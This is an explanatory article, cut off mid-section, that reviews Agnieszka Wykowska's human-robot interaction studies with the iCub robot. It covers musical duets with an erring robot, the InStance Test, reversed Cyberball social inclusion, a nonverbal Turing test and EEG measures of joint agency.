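# Agnieszka Wykowska's joint action and social inclusion studies with humanoid robots

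## What the experiments measure: acting together and being included

Agnieszka Wykowska is a psychologist who studies how people behave toward robots. Her staff page at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa lists a 2008 doctorate from LMU Munich and her current post as head of the Social Cognition in Human-Robot Interaction unit. Most of the unit's experiments involve iCub, a child-sized humanoid research robot built at the institute. Participants play a melody with it, watch it move, or throw it a ball in a computer game, while the researchers record the participants' behavior and sometimes their brain responses.

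Much of this work grew out of InStance, a project that the European Research Council funded from 2017 to 2022 with about €1.5 million. Its starting point, as described in IIT's *Intentional stance for social attunement*, is that people look where another person points because they assume that person wants to show them something, but may not look when a machine's arm swings in the same direction. A robot with a face, eyes and hands falls somewhere between the two, and the group wants to know when people treat it as a partner and when as a tool. The project description says that ascribing intentions to a robot "presumably" helps to draw people into social interaction with it.

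Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng (2016) argued in *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* that humanoid robots offer psychologists a good compromise between control and realism. An experimenter can change one element of a robot's movement and hold the rest constant, which a human actor can't do, and the robot still has more social presence than a drawing of a face.

*Joint action with artificial agents* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022), the group's central study of partnership, measured how steadily people played a musical duet with a robot or a computer program, and whether they then included that partner in a ball-tossing game. Psychologists developed both measures to study interactions between humans, and what researchers can learn about a robot from them depends on how they work with humans.

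### Joint action and signaling

Joint action is roughly defined by Knoblich, Butterfill and Sebanz (2011), in *Psychological Research on Joint Action*, as people coordinating what they do in space and time to bring about a result together. *Understanding others’ distal goals from proximal communicative actions* describes an example in which two people carry a sofa toward a staircase that the one walking backward cannot see. The one walking forward exaggerates an upward movement of the sofa, and the partner feels the lift and knows that stairs are coming.

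This is sensorimotor signaling, which means changing how one moves so that a partner can predict the movement. The movement still serves its practical purpose, such as getting a sofa up the stairs, but it also communicates something to the partner. *The body talks*, a review of the field by Pezzulo, Donnarumma and colleagues, uses this double purpose to distinguish signaling from merely leaking information. A running gazelle that leaves tracks a lion can follow, for example, is not communicating with the lion.

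Signaling takes extra effort, as when someone lifts a sofa higher than necessary or exaggerates a reach. In *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013) modeled the trade-off between this effort and its benefits mathematically. In their example, a volleyball player can pass left or right while a teammate tries to guess which. Each pass corresponds to a range of possible arm movements, some more probable than others, and the two ranges overlap early in the movement. A player passing left can help the teammate by choosing movements that are likely for a left pass and unlikely for a right one.

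In the model, the player balances staying close to the ordinary way of making the pass against helping the teammate recognize it. Departure from the ordinary movement is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The benefit of signaling is measured by the player's estimate of the probability that the teammate will recognize the pass correctly. The player chooses the amount of signaling that gives the best balance, which can be zero. In simulations, the exaggeration was greatest early on, when the two movements were hard to tell apart, and had largely faded by the end.

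Experiments with human pairs fit this account fairly well. Pezzulo and colleagues review tasks in which only one person, the leader, knew the goal. Leaders stopped signaling once they could infer that the follower had worked out the pattern, and people signaled less when it took more effort. The reviewers call this behavior intentional, meaning that people adjust it according to its effort and benefit, whether or not they are aware of doing so.

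### Regular timing as a signal

Duet partners may know which note comes next but not exactly when it will come. They can help each other by keeping their timing regular, which a researcher can look for in the intervals between taps or key presses.

Two imaginary people each tap a key six times. The first leaves intervals of 480, 520, 500, 510 and 490 milliseconds, and the second leaves 400, 600, 500, 550 and 450. Both average 500 milliseconds, so they are equally fast, but their variability, measured as a standard deviation, is very different. The first person's intervals differ from the average by −20, +20, 0, +10 and −10. The squares of these differences add up to 1,000. Dividing by four, one less than the number of intervals, gives 250, whose square root is 15.8, so the standard deviation is 15.8 milliseconds. The same steps give 79.1 milliseconds for the second person. A partner who always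 expects the next tap after 500 milliseconds would miss by 12 milliseconds on average with the first person and by 60 with the second.

So low variability is useful to a partner, but that doesn't show that people lower it for the partner's sake. The best evidence that they do comes from pairs of humans. In *Making oneself predictable*, Vesper et al. (2011) had pairs coordinate key presses and found that people varied less than when they did the task alone. The less they varied, the better they coordinated. When two people worked side by side on independent tasks, lower variability was not linked to better coordination.

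Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2013) later tested the idea more strictly in *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability*. They asked 12 pairs of students to steer cursors to a target and arrive at the same moment. In one condition, a partition hid each person's screen and movements from the other. If people steady their movements to help a partner who has little other information, they should do it most when the partition is there. The pairs did move faster and less variably with the partition, and they coordinated just as well as when they could see each other.

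Speed matters because faster actions tend to be less variable anyway. If the second tapper above doubled the pace and kept the same relative unevenness, the standard deviation would halve to about 40 milliseconds, even without trying to coordinate. When Vesper and colleagues controlled for speed, variability still predicted how well pairs coordinated behind the partition, but speed no longer predicted it once they controlled for variability.

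Inferring signaling from steadier timing takes more steps when the partner is a robot. On the cost-benefit account, steadying one's timing is worth the effort only if the partner can use it, so a person who plays more regularly beside iCub may be treating the robot as able to do so. But people also play less evenly when something startles or distracts them, and a robot that breaks down in an odd way might do either. Signals can also take forms other than regularity. Sacheli et al. (2026) place movement signals on a continuum from predictability to surprise, with adults adjusting their movements according to whether they want to coordinate with someone or teach an infant. Lower variability is reasonable evidence of signaling when the rest of the situation supports that reading, but it cannot establish signaling by itself.

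### The intentional stance and the InStance Test

Tapping data don't directly measure what people think a robot is. To study that, the group uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what something will do. People can use the laws of physics, as a chemist does with molecules. They can rely on what the thing was built to do, as drivers do when they expect the brake to slow the car without knowing how brakes work. Or they can take the intentional stance and predict behavior by ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions. People who take this stance toward a robot need not believe that it has a mind, only treat it as if it had one for as long as that helps them predict its behavior.

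Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, turned the idea into a questionnaire, the InStance Test. Each of its 34 items shows a sequence of three photographs of iCub in action, such as grasping, pointing or looking. Below the photographs are two explanations, one mechanical (for example, the robot is calibrating) and one mental (it is curious). The respondent moves a slider from the middle, at 50, toward the more plausible explanation, with 0 at the mechanical end and 100 at the mental end. A person's score is the average over all the items.

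The first 106 respondents, all Italian speakers, averaged 40.73, a modest lean toward the mechanical. The paper stresses that this was significantly above zero, but that shows little, since only someone who dragged the slider all the way to the mechanical end on every item would score zero. The spread is more informative. Average scores for single items ranged from about 10 to 78, so the same robot looked like a machine in some scenes and like an agent with a mind in others. Of the 89 respondents with no experience of robots, 27 scored above 50 overall.

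Their answers also tended to cluster toward the two ends of the slider, which makes an average near 40 easy to misread. A person can average 40 by answering 40 on every item or by answering 10 on half the items and 70 on the other half, but only in the second case has the person clearly used mental explanations.

The score also has no human baseline. When Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a person in the photographs, participants found the task very strange and the person robotic, presumably because people rarely explain human behavior in mechanical terms such as motor calibration. The test is therefore most useful for comparing groups or two points in time. In *Effects of erring behavior*, for instance, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2021) gave it before and after a musical task with iCub.

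Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the items to 353 French speakers and cut them to 12. These 12 formed two clusters, which the researchers describe as scenes where iCub interacts with a human (average score 50.78) and scenes where it is alone (30.62). The 2019 analysis had found no such division, so what the items have in common is not quite settled. If the later result is right, being with a human is enough to make iCub look more like an agent with a mind, and a single overall score hides this difference. The scores correlated positively, at about 0.4, with a separate rating of how much agency people saw in the robot, as one would expect of two related but distinct ideas.

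A more basic limitation is that ratings of pictures and written scenarios capture how people think about a behavior in the abstract, not how they react to it directly. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, which reviews ways of measuring the stance, makes this point. It also applies to the InStance Test. A person could choose the mechanical sentence every time and still play along with iCub at the keyboard as they would with a fellow musician.

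### Cyberball and its reversal

The group's other measure of partnership doesn't require participants to explain anything. It comes from Cyberball, a computer game that the psychologist Kipling Williams and colleagues introduced in 2000 to study ostracism. The participant believes they are playing online with two or more other people, but a program controls the other players. In one condition, these players throw the ball to the participant as often as to anyone else. In the other, they throw it to the participant twice at the start and then never again. Afterwards, the participant typically fills in a questionnaire about mood and four needs: belonging, self-esteem, control and a sense of meaningful existence.

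The effect is surprisingly strong for such a dull game. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 studies with 11,869 participants and found that excluded and included players differed on average by more than 1.4 standard deviations, where psychologists usually call 0.8 large. *Facing ostracism* reports that being ignored hurts even when the experimenters have told participants that the other players are not real. People evidently respond socially when cartoon figures ignore them, but this does not mean they mind when somebody ignores a cartoon figure or a robot.

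To find out, the Genoa group reversed the game. In *Social inclusion of robots depends on the way a robot is presented* (Roselli, Ciardo and Wykowska, 2022), the participant plays with an avatar of iCub and an avatar of a supposed human. The human avatar throws to iCub twice and then leaves it out, while iCub throws to both players equally often. The participant has half a second to choose a receiver after getting the ball. The researchers measure the share of the participant's throws that go to the robot, rather than how the participant feels, as in the original game. They call this social inclusion, or re-inclusion when the other player has stopped throwing to the robot.

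With two possible receivers, a participant who throws to iCub 50% of the time shows no preference between them, but does not make up for the other human never throwing to iCub. Suppose the participant makes 100 throws, 50 to each player, and iCub passes its 50 balls evenly, 25 to the participant and 25 to the other human. The other human has then caught 75 balls and iCub 50. For both to catch equally often, the participant would have to throw to iCub about two times in three.

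Something other than the robot may also push the share slightly off 50%. In this version iCub always stood on the left of the screen and the human on the right, each with its own key, and Roselli and colleagues recruited only right-handed people. Under time pressure, a habit of favoring one hand could shift the share by a few percentage points. Comparing the same person's throws at two moments removes most of this bias if the habit stays the same.

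## A musical duet with a robot that makes mistakes

In the duet study, participants played with either iCub or a computer algorithm, and Ciardo and colleagues programmed both partners to make mistakes. Some mistakes were human-like and simulated a memory lapse, while others were mechanical, with the partner tapping back and forth in a loop. The ball-tossing game followed the duet.

This design separates humanlike physical form from humanlike behavior, which usually go together. Comparing iCub, which has a face and hands, with the algorithm, which has neither, tests the effect of physical form. Comparing the memory slip with the loop tests the effect of behavior. The researchers could also see whether people react differently to the same kind of error when a humanoid robot makes it.

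*Effects of erring behavior in a human-robot joint musical task* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2021) described errors of this sort in more detail. All the participants played with iCub, which made an error in 60% of the repetitions of the melody. For half of them, iCub pressed one wrong key, and for the other half, it broke off the melody and moved back and forth between two keys in what the researchers call an "endless" loop.

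A loop disrupts a duet far more than a wrong key does. If the pair played an eight-note melody ten times, with an error in six of them, wrong keys would spoil six of the robot's 80 notes. Loops that started halfway through the melody would leave 24 notes unplayed, and the pair would finish only four melodies together. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from how human the error seemed or from how much of the duet it disrupted.

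### How people reacted to the errors

Participants' playing varied less with human-like errors than with mechanical ones when their partner was iCub, but more when it was the computer. The kind of error affected social inclusion only for people who had played with the robot.

| Partner | Playing varied less with | Did the kind of error affect inclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| iCub | Human-like errors | Yes |
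| Computer | Mechanical errors | No |

In their abstract, Ciardo and colleagues give the direction of the timing differences but not their size. They give neither for inclusion, so the abstract doesn't show which robot people threw the ball to more often. People might have favored the robot that had made human-like slips, or they might have favored one that had just broken down, out of something like sympathy.

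The word "only" in the inclusion result may also be too strong, because an effect can pass the usual threshold for statistical significance in one group and narrowly miss it in another even when the two effects are almost the same size. Showing that the robot and the computer differ requires testing one effect directly against the other. The difference between the partners is much clearer for timing because of the reversal.

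In the computer's row of the table, the kind of error changed how steadily people played but had no detectable effect on whether they threw the ball to their partner. If steadier playing meant that people were treating the computer more as a partner, this didn't carry over into the ball game. The two tasks may measure different things, or the ball game may be too coarse to detect a small change in attitude.

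### Errors and the intentional stance

In the 2021 experiment, Ciardo and colleagues compared participants' InStance Test scores before and after the musical task. Mechanical errors lowered the scores, so people who saw iCub get stuck became less inclined to describe it in terms of intentions.

Testing the same people twice is a strength, since people differ a lot in how they see iCub to begin with. Participants were reportedly less inclined to see iCub as having a mind after it made mechanical errors, but this doesn't mean that human-like errors had the opposite effect. On this evidence, a designer could avoid making a robot look more like a machine by preventing it from freezing in loops. The evidence doesn't show that adding wrong notes on purpose would make the robot seem to have a mind.

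It is also unclear how far the change went beyond the errors themselves. Someone who has just seen iCub stuck between two keys might reasonably infer that a photograph shows it calibrating or malfunctioning, but this effect may fade once the robot works properly again.

The two papers may not be independent evidence that mechanical failures make people treat iCub less as a partner, because the same people may have taken part in both. Ciardo and colleagues don't say in either abstract whether the 2021 participants were also the robot group in the 2022 paper. The papers share three authors, a musical task with iCub and very similar descriptions of the errors, and they appeared about six months apart.

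Ciardo and Wykowska later brought the findings together in a 2023 workshop review of how human-like failures affect signaling, intentionality attribution and social inclusion of iCub. CORDIS's *Temporal Adaptation and anticipation Mechanisms in Human-Robot interaction*, the European Commission's record of a project that Ciardo carried out, lists the review. The listing is equally consistent with a single group of people who completed several measures and with separate experiments. Until it is clear which is true, it is safer to count the two papers as one body of evidence than as a finding and its replication.

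If the participants were the same, the researchers could check whether the people whose InStance scores fell the most also played the least evenly. Group averages can't show this, because mechanical errors could lower the scores of some participants and disrupt the timing of others.

### Is steadier playing a signal?

Ciardo and colleagues treat lower variability as a mark of sensorimotor signaling. But they compare two kinds of robot error, and the difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's timing varies when they play alone. For example, timing might vary by 60 milliseconds beside a robot that makes slips and by 80 beside one that gets stuck in loops. If people also vary by 80 alone, they have steadied their timing for the robot that makes slips. If they vary by 60 alone, they are playing normally with that robot, and the loops have disrupted their timing with the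 other.

Only the first case looks like signaling, and researchers can't tell the two apart without measuring how each person plays alone. Vesper and colleagues took such a measurement in their cursor-steering experiment, where every participant did the task alone before and after the joint part.

There is good evidence that a partner's mistakes disturb people's playing. Sacheli, Musco and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms for mutual support in motor interactions*, had participants take turns with a virtual partner playing four-note melodies. In half of the trials, the researchers swapped the notes that the partner's buttons produced, so that the partner either played a wrong note or reached the right note with an unexpected button press. After these errors, participants' average response time rose from 563 to 637 milliseconds and their accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.6%. When participants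 played their own notes with no shared melody, the swap did not affect their speed.

Sacheli and colleagues think people have an implicit tendency to correct a partner's error by producing the action the partner should have produced. This reaction is social in that it depends on a shared melody. But it isn't signaling, because the participant isn't trying to make anything clear to the partner.

Slowing down after errors can by itself make a person's response times more variable overall. Suppose the response times have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, both after errors and after correct playing, and 60% of the responses follow an error. If errors slow the person by 74 milliseconds, as in the melody task, the standard deviation over all responses rises to about 106. If a more disruptive error slows the person by 200 milliseconds, it rises to 140. A researcher who pooled all the responses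 would find much more variability with the more disruptive error, even though the variability within each set of responses hadn't changed.

Errors can also have the opposite effect. In another part of Ciardo's project, pairs of humans played a musical task as leader and follower, sometimes with errors built into it. According to CORDIS, the time gap between the two players varied less when the task included errors than when the sequences were correct. The project attributes this to people deliberately controlling their timing in advance and relying mostly on correcting gaps after they appeared, rather than on predicting their partner. People who expect errors seem to prepare for them, which can make a duet steadier without any signal between the players. However, the study measured the gap between the players, so the result doesn't directly show how evenly each of them played.

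Some people are better than others at keeping time with a partner. *Individual differences in temporal anticipation and adaptation* (2015) reports that people's ability to adapt to timing changes best predicted how closely they synchronized, while adaptation and anticipation both predicted how consistently they did so. If different people played with the robot and with the computer, chance differences in these skills between small groups could distort the comparison.

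Loops made people play less evenly than memory slips did when the partner was the robot, but the effect reversed when the partner was the computer. This reversal is the best argument against explaining the result as mere disruption. Loops last longer and ruin more of the melody, but that should have made people play unevenly with the computer too. A general rise or fall in attention after mechanical errors can't explain the reversal either. The explanation has to involve what people thought or perceived about the partner.

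Brain imaging offers some independent support for the idea that a partner's identity matters when it makes mistakes. Musco and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, told participants that they were playing short melodies with either a person or a computer, and showed them a hand or a robotic piston. The same program generated both partners' responses, with errors in half of the trials. The researchers could tell from brain activity after an error which partner the participant had, but only when the two shared the goal of playing the melody. Participants adapted their behavior after errors with both partners, which is a reason not to treat adaptation alone as a sign that people see a partner as human.

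The reversal could have an explanation other than signaling. In both conditions where people played more steadily, the error suited the partner, with the humanoid making a humanlike mistake and the computer getting stuck as a machine might. People may find it easier to keep playing when they can make sense of a partner's mistake. Their lower variability would then reflect how well they could predict the partner, not an effort to help the partner predict them.

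*How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* makes this more plausible. Sabu, Curioni and colleagues (2020) connected participants to a partner with an elastic band while both aimed at targets, so that the partner's movements pulled on the participant's hand. Widely varying pulls made participants less accurate when the order was unpredictable, but predictability offset this effect. The disturbance was physical, so the comparison with wrong notes is loose. Still, the experiments show that the effect of a disruptive partner depends on whether people can predict the disruption as well as on how large it is.

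The result for the computer fits this explanation better than it fits signaling. Signaling helps only if the partner can use it, and a person might reasonably think that a robot that forgets a note is still listening and that one caught in a loop is not. It is much harder to see why anyone would signal more to a looping program than to one that had made a mistake on a single note. A defender of the signaling account could reply that people signal whenever they have a clear idea of what their partner is, but the account would then depend on the same matching of error to partner, with signaling as an additional assumption.

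An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some participants that the partner can't hear them. Signaling should then disappear, while any benefit from a predictable partner should remain. Vesper and colleagues used another check that might work here, matching each person's movements with the partner's movements from a different trial and recalculating how well the two coordinated. This shuffling reduced coordination less when a partition hid the partner, as it should if people were trying to be steady in general instead of reacting to each movement. In the duet, such general steadiness should appear even in repetitions where the robot plays correctly, whereas a reaction to errors should be strongest just after them.

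### Varying how the robot keeps time

A later study examined the robot's timing rather than its mistakes. *The role of sensory motor information on agency attribution in human-robot interaction* (Ciardo, Keller and Wykowska, 2025) describes a joint tapping task in which people played a melody with iCub. It is a conference abstract, and the same text had already appeared as *Human-likeness in sensorimotor synchronization parameters facilitates coordination and shared agency perception* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2024), so the two abstracts count as one study.

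iCub's taps followed a model of how people synchronize, which van der Steen and Keller (2013), in *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization*, had set out a decade earlier. Adaptation means reacting to a gap that has already opened between one's own tap and the partner's. Anticipation means predicting when the partner's next tap will come. The researchers varied how much of each iCub used from one block of the task to the next, so that its timing did or did not resemble a human's.

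CORDIS describes five settings, two with adaptation alone and three that combined adaptation with anticipation. In one version of the task, iCub always played the same sequence as the participant, and in another it played a different sequence in 30% of the repetitions.

With human-like settings, the two partners tapped closer together in time on average, and the gap between their taps varied less. After each block, participants rated their sense of joint agency, the feeling of controlling an action together with a partner. The settings affected these ratings, and Ciardo and colleagues conclude that human-like timing increased the sense of joint agency.

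The way the two partners' corrections add up can explain at least part of the better synchrony. Suppose both keep the same tempo, but the person taps 40 milliseconds after the robot. If the person makes up half of the gap on the next tap and the robot ignores it, 20 milliseconds remain. If the robot also makes up half, the gap closes. But if the robot makes up the whole gap while the person makes up half, they overshoot, and the person taps 20 milliseconds before the robot. In general, when the person corrects a share *a* of the gap and the robot corrects a share *b*, the next gap is (1 − *a* − *b*) times the last one.

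Real tapping is more variable than in this example, and anticipation complicates it further. The example still shows why a robot that corrects moderately can be easier to play with than one that never adjusts or adjusts too much, whatever the person believes about the robot. iCub was the only partner in the study, so a drum machine running the same model might have produced the same improvement.

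The agency ratings bear more directly on the question of partnership because they measure how the interaction felt to the participant. But people gave them right after playing blocks that varied in how well they kept time with the robot. They may have felt more shared control because iCub adjusted to them in a human way, or because the block had gone well. Comparing blocks with equally good synchrony but different settings would help distinguish these explanations.

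## Who is acting? Robot timing and shared control

In the 2025 tapping study, changing iCub's timing affected how well people stayed in sync with it. Timing can also help people tell whether a person or a program is controlling the robot.

### A nonverbal Turing test

For *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (2022), Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska seated pairs of people in separate rooms, each beside an iCub. Colored shapes appeared on a screen, and the person and the robot each pressed a button for one color only. Sometimes a program decided when iCub pressed, and sometimes the person's partner operated it from the other room. After 100 trials, participants guessed whether a person or a program had controlled the robot.

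The researchers call this a variation of a nonverbal Turing test. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with an unseen partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. In this study, participants had to judge from the timing of button presses alone. Wykowska told Wells, in *A new robotic twist on the “Turing test” fools human subjects*, that the group avoids talking about intelligence in this study, partly because it is hard to say what makes even a human intelligent.

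The team built the program by slightly varying an average profile of how quickly and accurately people respond, as Ciardo explains in IIT's *Human-like features in robot behaviour* (2022). The program's reaction times fell within the human range but were not distributed like people's, which usually cluster together with a tail of much slower responses.

In an invented example, a person responds after 350, 350, 350, 350 and 600 milliseconds, an average of 400 milliseconds with a standard deviation of about 112. A program that responds after 250, 350, 400, 450 and 550 milliseconds has the same average and standard deviation, but its responses are spread evenly around the average. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to notice the person's occasional long delays.

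Participants recognized the human more often than chance would predict. According to Wells, when the program was in control they were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that the program passed and suggest that people may use the range of a robot's timing as a hint of humanness.

### Could people tell the difference?

A program can pass this test even if people have some ability to tell it from a human. The table shows two imaginary groups of participants.

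| | Answer "human" when a human is in control | Answer "human" when the program is in control | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some ability | 60% | 50% | 55% | 0.25 |
| Preference for "human" | 60% | 60% | 50% | 0 |

The last column, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well people distinguish two things, regardless of any preference for one answer. It is calculated by converting each percentage into a position on a normal distribution and subtracting one position from the other. Answering "human" 60% of the time corresponds to about 0.25 standard deviations above the middle, and 50% corresponds to the middle, so d′ is about 0.25. This is a weak ability, but people with no ability would score zero.

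Both groups recognize the human above chance, but the second does so only because it tends to answer "human", which also makes it wrong about the program 60% of the time. Judging whether the real participants could tell the human from the program therefore requires their accuracy on both.

News reports disagree on how often participants were right about the program. Wells reports that they were right 50% of the time, whereas Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game* reports that they were wrong more than half the time. The first figure fits better with the researchers' conclusion that people were sensitive to humanness, but even a result of exactly 50% is uncertain. If 50 people each gave one answer and half were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

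A stricter test would require people to call the program human as often as they call a real person human. On the figures Wells gives, the program would fall somewhat short. This comparison requires a real person in some of the trials, which not every such test has. In the gaze-based *A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, participants judged whether a human or a computer controlled a virtual character's eye movements, but it was always a computer. This design can show which behavior people find human-like, but not whether they can recognize a human.

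The task also gave the program little opportunity to make a mistake, because a button press reveals little more than its timing. *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents* describes a virtual-reality mirror game of continuous movement in which participants correctly identified their partner in about 74% of interactions. They may have noticed that the artificial partner could not sustain rapid changes of speed. But richer tasks don't always make a machine easy to identify. In *AI or human?*, 34 participants could not reliably tell AI-operated robots from human-operated ones, even though one of the tasks was handing over a package.

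### Measuring the sense of joint agency

A sense of joint agency with a robot is the feeling that CORDIS's *What is key to working harmoniously with robots?* sums up as "We did that together". This is different from guessing who controls the robot. Researchers can ask people to rate the feeling, as in the tapping study, or look for indirect signs of it.

*Sense of agency in joint action*, a review of this research, describes two such signs. Intentional binding is the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. In a typical task, a person presses a button, hears a tone shortly after and estimates the delay. Shorter estimates suggest a stronger sense of having caused the tone. Sensory attenuation is a weaker response to a sound one has produced oneself. Researchers can detect it with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical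 activity from the scalp. They look mainly at the N1 (or N100), a response about a tenth of a second after the sound, and the P2, which follows it.

To study joint agency, the Genoa group compares how the same person responds to their own actions and to a partner's. Suppose a tone always follows a press by 500 milliseconds. Someone who estimates the delay as 400 milliseconds after their own press and 480 after their partner's seems to feel in control of only their own press. If the estimates are 400 and 405, the researchers would infer joint agency.

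The evidence for joint agency is therefore the absence of a difference, but a noisy measure or a small sample can also hide a difference. Even if the estimates really were alike, for example both 480, the person might feel less in control of their own action rather than more involved in the partner's. Estimates from the same person acting alone would help to rule this out.

### Meeting iCub before working with it

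Navare, Ciardo and colleagues ran two experiments with iCub in *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the sense of joint agency* (2024). The task was to move a cursor to a target on a screen and then confirm its position, which triggered a tone. A preprint with a matching design, *Neural markers of self-other integration in joint action* (2023), gives interval estimates as the behavioral measure. The researchers also recorded EEG.

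In the first experiment, iCub performed the task mechanically. Before the task in the second, according to CORDIS, participants talked with the robot, exchanged glances and watched videos with it, while iCub showed human-like emotional responses. Participants experienced joint agency only in the second experiment. Navare and colleagues conclude from the EEG that these participants predicted the sounds of the robot's actions about as accurately as those of their own, and that their brains processed the two in similar ways.

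The researchers attribute the difference to perceived intentionality. But a person who has chatted with iCub and seen it laugh at a film also knows the robot better and probably likes it more. The EEG result does not establish which explanation is correct, because knowing how a robot behaves could also make its actions easier to predict.

The group's earlier work with shared videos helps with part of this problem. Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024), in *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, describe an experiment in which participants watched videos with iCub. For some, the robot greeted them, made eye contact, laughed at funny scenes and looked worried at frightening ones. A hidden experimenter helped run the opening conversation. For others, iCub calibrated its motors and beeped at events in the films. Scores on the InStance Test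 rose after the human-like version and did not change after the mechanical one. The researchers repeated the experiment in Singapore with the same result.

So spending time with iCub is not enough to make people see it as having intentions, which counts against the simplest version of the familiarity explanation. Liking is harder to rule out as an explanation, since a robot that greets people and laughs with them is surely more appealing than one that beeps. The experiment also measured how people describe the robot, not whether they feel joint agency with it.

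Researchers could test this directly by running both versions of the video session before the cursor task and asking participants how much they liked the robot. They could also include a friendly robot that was obviously playing a recording. If joint agency appeared with that robot too, perceived intention would seem less important.

### When a human supplies the timing

In *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues in the sense of joint agency* (Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues, 2026), the group tested whether human timing alone could produce joint agency. Participants did a joint task with another person and with a robot that another person controlled. They worked with the robot in two sessions. The researchers truthfully told them in one session that a person was controlling it, and told them in the other that it was pre-programmed. The robot's timing was human in both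 sessions, so only the description changed.

The researchers expected people to see less intention in a robot they believed was pre-programmed. But participants' interval estimates did not differ between their own actions and their partner's, whether the partner was a human or the robot. The N100 and the readiness potential, a slow build-up of brain activity before a movement, did not differ either. Navare and colleagues conclude that human timing may be enough for joint agency, whatever people think of the robot's intentions.

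This doesn't have to contradict the 2024 result. A robot might need either human timing or a convincing show of intention, but not both. But the 2026 conclusion rests on finding no difference in any session, which would also happen if the measures were too insensitive. Testing the same people with a mechanically timed robot would have shown whether the measures could detect a lack of joint agency.

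The false description of the robot as pre-programmed may also have failed to convince some participants, who may have sensed that a person was controlling it. In the nonverbal Turing test, people recognized at above-chance rates, from timing alone, that a human was behind iCub's button presses.

Results for the human and robot partners did differ in one exploratory analysis. Beta activity, a brain rhythm connected with movement, suggested that people disengaged from the joint action earlier with the robot than with the human. If this holds up in a study designed to test it, people may share control with a robot much as they do with a person but stop attending sooner.

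### What the indirect measures pick up

Intentional binding may depend less on intention than its name suggests. In *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency toward artificial agents*, Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2026) built a "ghost button" that a computer lowered as though an invisible finger were pressing it. A tone followed, and participants used a rotating clock hand to report when they had heard it. Binding occurred even though no human or robot was visibly acting.

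Roselli and colleagues interpret this as a vicarious sense of agency, a feeling of authorship over another agent's action. But people could simply have been linking a cause with its effect, an objection to binding measures that the researchers discuss. The result does not contradict the 2024 finding. The ghost-button experiment compared tones that followed a press with tones that followed nothing, whereas the joint-agency studies compare a partner's actions with one's own. A mechanical iCub could produce some binding, but less than a person's own action does.

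In an independent study, *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency in embodied joint action*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) had people move a cursor with a motorized arm, either alone, with a computer or with another person. In the joint conditions, the cursor stayed midway between the two partners' positions, and each participant could feel the other's pull. Participants pressed a virtual button and estimated the delay before a tone. Binding was no stronger with a human than with a computer. People who reported more agency showed more binding in human pairs, but not when the partner was a computer. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict what happens, not whether they see the partner as having intentions.

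The EEG measures are not much easier to interpret. In *I, You, Robot*, Egan, Weber and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people a button press by a human hand, by a robotic hand supposedly controlled by a person, or by a robotic hand controlled by a computer. The N1 was significantly weaker than for unpredictable tones only when a human was in control. This could reflect a response to human agency, but the N1 did not differ significantly among the three kinds of press. The P2 was weaker than for unpredictable tones in all three cases.

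At a 2026 conference, Gao and colleagues from the Genoa group presented a poster on robots that express intentions. According to its title, as listed by IIT, the robot's expression of intentionality "enhances sensory attenuation but reduces subjective joint agency". The neural marker therefore suggested more joint agency, but participants reported less.

An older study from the group suggests a possible explanation. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) found that people felt less in control of their own actions when they saw a robot as an intentional agent. People also feel less responsible for an outcome when other people are present. When a robot seems to have its own intentions, people may credit it with an outcome they produced together. The 2025 tapping study changed the robot's timing instead of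 its apparent intentions, and human-like settings raised the ratings. A robot may strengthen the feeling of shared control by adjusting to its partner, but weaken it by appearing to have its own intentions.

People can also come to feel close to iCub when they control it rather than interact with it as a partner. In *Two minds, one body*, Woźniak, Haxhi and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 24 pairs of people who jointly operated one iCub, each controlling one arm. In an earlier experiment with this setup, participants reported a much stronger overlap between themselves and both the robot and the other person. Controlling the robot's body was enough to make it feel more like part of themselves, even though the two people chose every movement and the robot had no intentions of its own to express.

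## Do people throw the ball to the robot?

A person can share control of a task with iCub without preferring it to anyone else. The ball-tossing game tests preference more directly, because participants repeatedly choose whether to throw to iCub or another human. Besides the game that followed the duet, the Genoa group has run two online ball-tossing studies with avatars and one with the physical robot.

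### A fair game with British and Chinese participants

Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska (2021), in *Cultural Values, but not Nationality, Predict Social Inclusion of Robots*, recruited 120 people online, half British and half Chinese, and analyzed the results of 115. They expected people from a collectivist culture, which values loyalty to the group and harmony within it, to be more willing to include a robot. Individuals don't always share their country's values, so participants also filled in a scale measuring their own collectivism. Another questionnaire measured how much they thought robots had human characteristics such as intentions, desires and free will.

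Participants then played with an avatar of iCub and an avatar of a young man introduced as Davide. In this game, both avatars threw equally often to each of the other players, and nobody left the robot out.

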